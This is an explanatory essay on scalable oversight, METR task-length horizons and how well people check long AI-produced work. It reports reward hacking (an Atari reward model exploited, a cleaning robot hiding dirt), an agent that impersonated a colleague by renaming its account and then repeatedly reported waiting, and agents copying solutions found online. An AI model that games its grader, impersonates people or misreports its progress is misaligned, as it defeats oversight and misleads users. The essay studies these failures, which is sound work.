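# Task length and the divide between AI work that people can check and work they cannot

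## Checked work, unchecked work and the argument from length

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run code, open files and work through many steps without a person operating it. Companies train and test these systems largely by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Scoring requires a person or program that can tell good work from bad at a reasonable cost, so companies tend to use tasks with clear answers, most of which would take a skilled person minutes or hours. Meanwhile, people are giving agents longer and longer jobs, such as building software or analysing a large dataset, and trusting much of the result without checking it.

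One explanation for the gap is length. People check short work but not long work, and good marks on short work are weak evidence about the quality of long work. This explanation rests on separate claims about cost, error and delay, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

### How a model learns from judged work

Once a model can produce text, developers shape its behaviour with judgements of its work. Some judgements come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe this method as very effective when raters can tell whether the behaviour is good or bad. Raters cannot score everything, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings, and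 it scores most of the attempts. Other judgements come from automatic checks. A coding task comes with tests that the agent's program passes or fails, and a maths problem comes with a known answer.

Wherever the judgement comes from, it reaches the model as a number. In one common procedure, the model attempts the same task several times, and training depends on how far each attempt's score is from the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass their tests and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the choices in the failing attempts less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. If nobody can tell which attempts are better and all eight get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

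A grader who tells the attempts apart by the wrong feature can do more damage than no grader. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a case from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. Over time, the reward model gave the agent higher scores while its actual score in the game collapsed. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how work is graded instead of doing the work as intended.

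Burns and colleagues worry about the same failure at a larger scale. If a future model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether the code followed the user's intentions, whether it was safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. They could still rate the code, and the model would still be trained on those ratings.

### A 40-hour task and a two-hour review

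A user might give an agent a data analysis that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The agent may well finish overnight, but task length means the time a skilled person would need, regardless of the agent's speed. The work divides into 80 half-hour steps, such as merging the files, deciding how to handle incomplete records, fitting models, drawing charts and, finally, writing a summary. The user has two hours to review the result.

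Two hours of checking spread over 80 steps comes to 90 seconds a step. The user could instead redo four steps properly, but if one step is bad and it is equally likely to be any of the 80, they would miss it 19 times out of 20. Most users would probably just read the summary, look hard at the charts and run the code once. That is an outcome check, which judges only the finished result. A process check judges the steps that led to the result, using the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and the responses it received during the task.

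Suppose that at step 12 the agent dropped every record with a missing field. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this example to show that dropping incomplete records can change the population that an analysis represents. The choice may be reasonable. But the code runs and the charts look normal, so an outcome check passes unless the user thinks to count the rows. A process check would catch the change if the user spent the 90 seconds on step 12 looking at the right line.

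Automatic tests have the same weakness. For one part of a benchmark, Sun and colleagues altered working software in 500 places so that it departed from its own documentation but still passed every existing test. In one example, the documentation required an exact match with the reference answer, but the altered program accepted answers that were similar in meaning. The 500 cases show that software can pass all its tests and still behave incorrectly, but they don't measure how often real agents produce such errors, because the researchers chose changes that the tests missed.

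An outcome check also creates a problem for training, because one score at the end of 80 steps does not show which steps earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that the learning algorithm has to solve this problem, so the user only has to judge outcomes.

Work is checkable if the available supervisor can establish its correctness with the time and resources they have. Checkability therefore depends on the supervisor as much as on the work. A statistician with a free week could check the 40-hour analysis, but the user might not be able to in two hours. Work is unchecked if somebody accepts it without having established its correctness, whether or not they could have. Work can therefore be both checkable and unchecked, as with a half-hour spreadsheet that someone accepts without opening.

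### Why work goes unchecked

Work may go unchecked because nobody is able to check it, because nobody has the money or staff to do so, or because nobody has got round to it yet. These cases call for different remedies. More money or staff will fix a shortage of reviewing hours, but won't help when no available person understands the question.

The literature makes roughly this distinction. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates the high cost of frequent human evaluation from the complexity that makes some behaviour hard to evaluate at all. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes from limited time, attention or care as a tractable problem. It treats the poor feedback that people give on hard examples, even with perfect information and plenty of time, as a fundamental one. An intermediate case arises when an evaluator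 could in principle find the information they need, but the research would take more effort than anyone can spend.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that happens to compare lack of knowledge with lack of time. One group of five people answered 100 exam questions, many of which needed specialised knowledge. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants were allowed only five. Working alone, four people in each group scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories. With help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes, participants raised their scores by up to 36 percentage points.

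The researchers left the fifth person in each group out of the results because these two did far better alone. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories. The story task was designed to leave participants short of time, yet one in five mostly coped. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but this result suggests that work described as too long for anyone to check is often too long only for a particular checker.

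Work that nobody has checked yet gets less attention in research, perhaps because having someone check it looks trivial, though it may not be. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people paid for their knowledge increasingly pass the work to chatbots. When that work is rating a model's answers, the answers are recorded as checked by a person even though no person has checked them.

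### Where the worry came from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named this worry scalable oversight and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The designer wants the robot to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Because nobody can spend that long on every training example, training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug scores well on them. One remedy they proposed was to show the agent its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and test whether it could learn nearly as fast as if it saw the reward every time. A first trial might use a random 10% of attempts.

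In this version, the designer knows what good work is, or at least has a way of finding out, but cannot check often enough. The only difficulty is the total time that checking takes. Cleaning an office is not a long task, but each check is slow and training requires many examples.

Two years later Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, observed that real tasks, such as running a business, lack the score that games come with, and proposed learning one from the user's feedback. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. In one of their examples an agent writes a fantasy novel, and the user would have to read the whole book to give a single reward. They suggested giving the user assistants, themselves trained on feedback, to summarise the plot or check the grammar. But they do not include length in their list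 of what makes outcomes hard for people to judge. The only item on the list that concerns time is delayed effects, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. The others are domains that are very technical (machine code), highly complex (a corporate network), very high-dimensional (the internal activations of a neural network) or unfamiliar.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano, who had co-written the 2016 paper, extended the worry from training to society. He observed that trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that is easy to measure over a short period. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep what works, but that method does not work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice. The same difference separates reducing reported crimes from preventing crime. Christiano argued that machine learning will widen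 the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search through many more strategies for the measurable one. The essay offers examples but no data. It also links two properties, easy to measure and quick to measure, that do not always occur together. A police force can count reported crimes every day and still not know whether crime has fallen.

Researchers have since taken two approaches to the problem. The first, scalable oversight, now means supplying reliable supervision, as labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that keeps working once models reach or pass human ability. In debate, for example, two models argue over an answer and a person judges between them. Most such proposals, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), rely on splitting a hard task into parts that are easier to evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with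 Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still describes accurate supervision of training as a critical problem when people cannot verify the work directly. The second approach, weak-to-strong generalization, keeps the weak supervisor and tests whether a strong model can learn more from its flawed labels than the labels contain. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels, but results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the limits to the supervisor's errors and to training the student so hard on its labels that it relies on them too much. A related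 method, easy-to-hard generalization, uses reliable labels on easy examples only, which is closer to the step from short work to long.

### The argument from length

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The cost of checking work grows with the length of the task.
2. Errors accumulate over a long task and may stay hidden.
3. The outcomes of long work come late.
4. So the tasks that developers use for training and testing are mostly short, and the work that goes unchecked is mostly long.
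5. Reliability on short, checked tasks does not establish reliability on long, unchecked ones.

Conclusion: length is the main divide between the work that people can check and the work that they cannot.

Premise 1 has obvious exceptions, and Leike and colleagues take one from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of searching, but anyone can verify a proposed trip quickly. The work of checking depends on how much material the checker has to examine, which can be small even when producing it took a lot of labour. The 40-hour analysis has no such shortcut, because its correctness depends on choices spread over 80 steps. How much real work resembles the analysis and how much resembles the round trip is an empirical question.

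For testing, premise 4 has decent support. METR, an organisation in Berkeley, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported in April that the hardest tasks in METR's collection take people about 30 hours, so the 40-hour analysis would already fall outside it. Like most benchmarks, the collection uses tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes, so a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which a company training frontier models could easily afford. Lee suspects that finding experienced programmers willing to give up several weeks would be harder.

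For training, the argument is more of an inference, and it follows the same reasoning as the cleaning robot example. A developer who wanted to train on 10,000 attempts at analyses like the one above, each with a two-hour human review, would need 20,000 hours of reviewing, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Even then, reviewers would have only 90 seconds for each step. An automatic test would take far less time, if someone could write one that catches a bad decision at step 12.

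Premise 5 relies on distribution shift, a difference between the tasks a model was trained or tested on and those that people use it for. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to clean offices and then works on a factory floor, where some of its habits are dangerous. Under premise 5, an agent's excellent marks on half-hour tasks don't establish how well it will handle the 40-hour analysis. It may still do very well, and the results of Burns and colleagues give some reason for hope, since models in their experiments did better than their supervision.

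Even if all five premises are true, they show only that length is one thing separating checked work from unchecked work, not that it is the main one, as the conclusion claims. To be the main one, length would have to separate the two better than other factors do, such as the supervisor's expertise and the vagueness of the goal. A user may be unable to check ten minutes' worth of machine code but have no trouble checking a week's worth of tidy bookkeeping.

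## How the length of a task is measured

Researchers use "length" for at least five things: the time a skilled person would need, the number of actions an agent takes, the amount of text it reads and writes, the elapsed time, and the number of decisions that depend on earlier ones. A task can be long by one measure and short by another, so whether length divides checked work from unchecked work depends partly on the measure.

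### Where the measures come apart

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its job was to get the location of some code from a colleague, Alex Turner, then download the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. There was less to review than the run's length of 98 actions and 22 minutes suggests, because only two actions changed anything outside the agent: the renaming and the message to the wrong person.

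Wang and colleagues also separate the length that a task requires from the length of a particular attempt. An agent that keeps failing and retrying can take 80 actions on a task that requires 20. The number of actions taken is therefore a poor measure for testing whether long tasks cause failure. Some runs are long because they are going badly, so long runs would fail more often than short ones even if length itself did not cause failure.

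In Vending-Bench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, an agent manages a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Clock time depends on who does the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, whereas a person would write part of it, run it and revise it. Clock time can also be much longer than the time spent working. Someone might spend an hour setting up a trial of two versions of a web page and then wait a month for the result.

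Dependence between decisions is the hardest of the five to count. In the 40-hour data analysis, a bad decision at step 12 affects every later step. Eighty unrelated half-hour spreadsheets would also take 40 hours, but a mistake in one would not affect the other 79. METR would treat the spreadsheets as a half-hour task done 80 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers their earlier attempts can understand.

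The premises of the argument from length involve different measures. The effort of checking depends mainly on how much material a reviewer has to read. Errors accumulate according to how many decisions build on earlier ones, and how late outcomes arrive depends on clock time. The time a skilled human would take has to serve as a proxy for all three. It works well enough for the 40-hour analysis but badly for the web page trial. Its advantage is that researchers can measure it without running an agent, so an agent's wasted effort cannot inflate it.

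The measured length of a task depends on who does it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer anywhere from 27 minutes to about an hour and a half. METR's task lengths are contractor lengths, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no background on the project.

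### From timed people to a 50% horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six of them take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to around 30 hours, and the remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. A program scores the result of every task.

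METR pays people to do the tasks while it times them. They have about five years of relevant professional experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, the University of California, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

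METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the n successful times by multiplying them together and taking the nth root. If two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the geometric mean is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. The ordinary average would be five hours. In a later note for METR, one of the researchers behind the 2025 paper estimated that using ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%, as it does in this example.

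Discarding the failures removes nearly half the attempts on the longer tasks, since only 286 of 558 succeeded. If someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than ten hours, but METR's calculation leaves it out. The researcher defends this choice by saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

Next, the agent attempts each task, usually six times. METR's staff review the runs that look like cheating, rescore them where necessary, and fit a curve to the results:

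P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task in human time. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that bring the curve closest to the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the chance of success is 1/2. This makes h the 50% horizon. The value of b controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

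The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds of success are (h/t)^b, or h/t when b = 1. With b = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, which is an 80% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. On a 16-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, or 20%, and on a task as long as the 40-hour analysis they are 1 to 10, or about 9%. A higher b brings the two horizons closer together. With b = 2, the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86.

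The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. The METR researcher warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. The 80% horizon is thus partly a by-product of the 50% horizon. METR's collection has far too few tasks to measure 99% reliability.

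According to METR, a 50% chance of success at a given task length means something between always succeeding on half of the tasks and succeeding half the time on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across the whole dataset. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, as METR's usual calculation assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore less likely to succeed on a second try than it would be if it had a 50% chance on every attempt.

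### The trend and the ceiling

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best at the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic, had 50% horizons of around 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months, and they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the trend continued, a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

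In January 2026 METR released a larger collection of 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The change in tasks affected the trend, at least over short periods. The table gives the doubling time in days under each collection.

| Models released since | 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, growth is faster under the new tasks because those tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of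 starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days by about 17.

By then the best models also failed few of METR's tasks. METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate the curve precisely, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, but Lee reported that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

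METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented results on public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and, by METR's estimates, far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Faisal attributes both figures to the news site The Information rather than to METR, so they deserve less weight than the January figures, which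 METR published itself.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. It falls between the January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. This doesn't show that growth has slowed since January, because the tasks have changed again. If the working-week figure is right and means 40 hours at 50% success, the 80% horizon would be about ten hours with b = 1, or eight hours if the fivefold gap from 2025 still holds.

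### How good the human times are

The longest tasks now matter most for the trend, but their lengths are the least reliably measured. In the January 2026 collection, 31 tasks take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The 2025 collection had 14 such tasks, six of them timed, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number it had timed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the length of 29% of all 228 tasks because METR could not get enough valid timings.

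The METR researcher argues that even large errors in individual task times barely change the slope of the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. But a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that an error in one direction across the long tasks could mislead METR about how much growth sped up in 2025. If the experts' estimates for long tasks were all twice the true length, and the timings for short tasks were right, recent models would appear to have gained one more doubling than they really had. Two years at 89 days per doubling make 8.2 doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time to about 101 days. The change is noticeable, but horizons would still be growing twelvefold a year.

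METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead carries the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, allowing for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no person completed. The analysis appeared on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, and AI produced almost all of its code. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be 17 or 92. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the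 true growth would be faster than the published trend. Testing for this bias requires data that METR has not released.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve for converting human time into difficulty for an AI, using all 228 tasks and 26 models at once. The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person longer are hardly any harder for a model. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

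To test the new curve, they fitted it with some groups of related tasks left out, then predicted the results on those tasks. The new curve did better than the METR method they used for comparison on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The researchers do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

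Their warning about tasks beyond the 30 hours that METR's collection then covered matters more for long work. The relationship may not stay close to a straight line there. If difficulty levels off somewhere past 30 hours, a model could go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon with little real improvement, but if difficulty rises more steeply, the same jump could take years. The tasks that METR added in November may help settle this, but only if their lengths are accurate, which is hard to check because timing even one person on a month-long task takes a month.

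### What a horizon does not tell a user

According to METR, a 40-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. An agent can also run unattended for a long time without having a long horizon. It could spend days on thousands of unrelated five-minute jobs, and the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner would presumably have kept waiting until someone stopped it.

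Users cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. The METR researcher notes that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. A 50% success rate can be useful when a quick test shows whether the agent succeeded, because the user can throw away the failures. With the 40-hour analysis, the same success rate would leave the user with a finished report and no idea whether the agent had succeeded. How much work people can delegate at a given horizon therefore depends on how easily they can recognise a failure. The researcher adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. An agent may need help half as often, but its mistakes are likely to be more complicated and take more work to fix.

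Companies' own records give a different estimate of how long a task an agent can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Putting the October figures into METR's formula, with three and six hours representing the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of between two and two and a half hours. This is a crude calculation from two numbers, but the result is well short of a working week.

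Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that agents can handle in real research. Part of the gap could come from whose hours each organisation counts. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, then two hours of their time might be 10 to 36 hours for one of METR's contractors, based on the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. That would explain most of the gap, but not why it is growing, as Naam also finds. He argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A difference in familiarity with the code should change the numbers by a roughly constant factor, without affecting the growth rate.

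Another explanation is that METR's tasks are unusually easy to score. Until November 2026, every task behind the chart had an automatic scoring program, so the trend describes checkable work. This weakens the argument from length, because it means that some 30-hour tasks are checkable. Once someone had chosen tasks with a clear measure of success and written the scoring program, the length of the work was no obstacle to judging the result. There is also reason to expect weaker performance on other kinds of work. The METR researcher points out that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, and do so extensively, so a benchmark of such tasks is likely to overstate the models' abilities. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

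Some of the November tasks were not scored automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports these results separately from the trend, which it describes as continuing on tasks that a program can check. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore best read as another figure for checkable work, on longer tasks than before.

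## How well people check long work

Premise 1 is that work gets harder to check as the task gets longer. A simple, direct test would be to plant a known number of errors in pieces of work of different lengths, give the work to equally skilled reviewers, and record how many errors they found and how long they took. Such experiments on work by AI agents seem to be very rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured related outcomes, such as whether reviewers accepted a piece of code or how often they commented on it.

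Reviewers miss errors for different reasons. There may be too much to read, or they may lack the context to recognise an error they can plainly see. The check may also fail to measure the quality that is wrong, as when a test confirms that code runs but not that other programmers could maintain it. Of these problems, only the amount of reading depends directly on length. A reviewer given twice the time can read twice as much, but won't necessarily learn the subject or think of a new test.

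### Code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automatic tests with full human review of the same code, so task length cannot explain why the two gave different results.

The earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR then read 15 of the submissions in full and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept as it stood.

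Four of the 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had an error in its core function that the developers' tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on these tasks. These estimates are rough, and the people who made them did not maintain the projects, although they could compare the submissions with the developers' own solutions.

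Reading the runs also revealed that in several of them the agent had found the developers' solution online. METR excluded those runs, but a benchmark that counted only passes would have recorded them as successes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison with better-placed reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, scored by automated tests. METR paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work. Some of the rejected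 patches were badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some did not solve the problem.

METR had experienced maintainers review 47 human-written patches that colleagues on their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches, since the maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks and rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptable. Still, the patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so having little to read does not guarantee a reliable verdict.

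The human solutions in the 2025 comparison were much larger, at over 500 lines on average. None of the larger submissions were acceptable, compared with about half of the smaller ones, but this does not establish that longer work fails review more often. The models, reviewers and projects were all different, and only four of the larger submissions had passed their tests. METR warns that the results are not strictly comparable.

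METR also converted the two sets of verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the sixfold gap comes entirely from the standard of judgement, since the patches were identical. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the first review.

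The maintainers recorded how long each review took, which is the figure needed for premise 1, but METR did not publish the times with its results.

How much this matters depends on the work. Large, mature projects have unusually strict rules about documentation and style, but someone who wants a single chart from a dataset may not care how tidy the code is. Other hidden faults are more serious. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that patches by agents and by people look much alike on standard code measures, but that the agents' patches contain significantly more redundancy. A reviewer who reads only the patch could easily miss this, because recognising a duplicate requires knowing what the project already contains.

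### Knowing what to look for

Some reviewers already know the research question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers, written by two research groups and not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for computing to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

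Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers found the choice of data poor and the conclusions unsupported. One agent was supposed to design a way of detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no working signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

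The reviewers had little to read. Both papers ran onto a tenth page of main text, one more than NeurIPS allows. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days, which is one reason they studied only two papers, but they do not report the hours. Most of that time presumably went into working out whether the experiments made sense, so six days of an agent's work took a long time to check even though the papers were short.

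They also argue that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question might fail to establish whether a finding is correct, new and useful. They did not show the papers to such reviewers to test this. They did use AI reviewers, one of which saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the character traits studied in one paper looked hand-picked. But it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones as if they mattered equally, and a separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

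The experts' main advantage in this case may have been knowing which flaws were fatal, more than spotting them. The evidence is limited because both papers were bad, and nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Ordinary peer reviewers have less context and less time. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The criticisms made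 by two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%. When AI reviewers raised a point that the human reviewers had not, the scientists judged it correct 81.8% of the time. The human reviewers had therefore missed or left out many valid criticisms, though neither result shows whether they lacked time, knowledge or interest.

A reviewer who lacks context can miss flaws even in very short work. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers asked a Claude model to pick the most relevant papers on their question and summarise them in 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read. The result seemed competent at first, but the researchers concluded that only someone who knew the field could spot its flaws, and that fixing them meant reading the papers.

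Length makes this problem worse in one respect, because someone who spends 40 hours on an analysis learns a lot about the data along the way, and a user who delegates the work does not. Some evidence for this comes from programming. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understood a key part, development of that piece would stop until somebody did. Such an audit would show whether the team had the context to judge the work, but not whether the work was right.

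### More code than reviewers can read

The best evidence on the volume of work to be checked comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes.

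The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, assuming the 89% still held in early 2025. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Human review also became thinner. The share of changes on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%.

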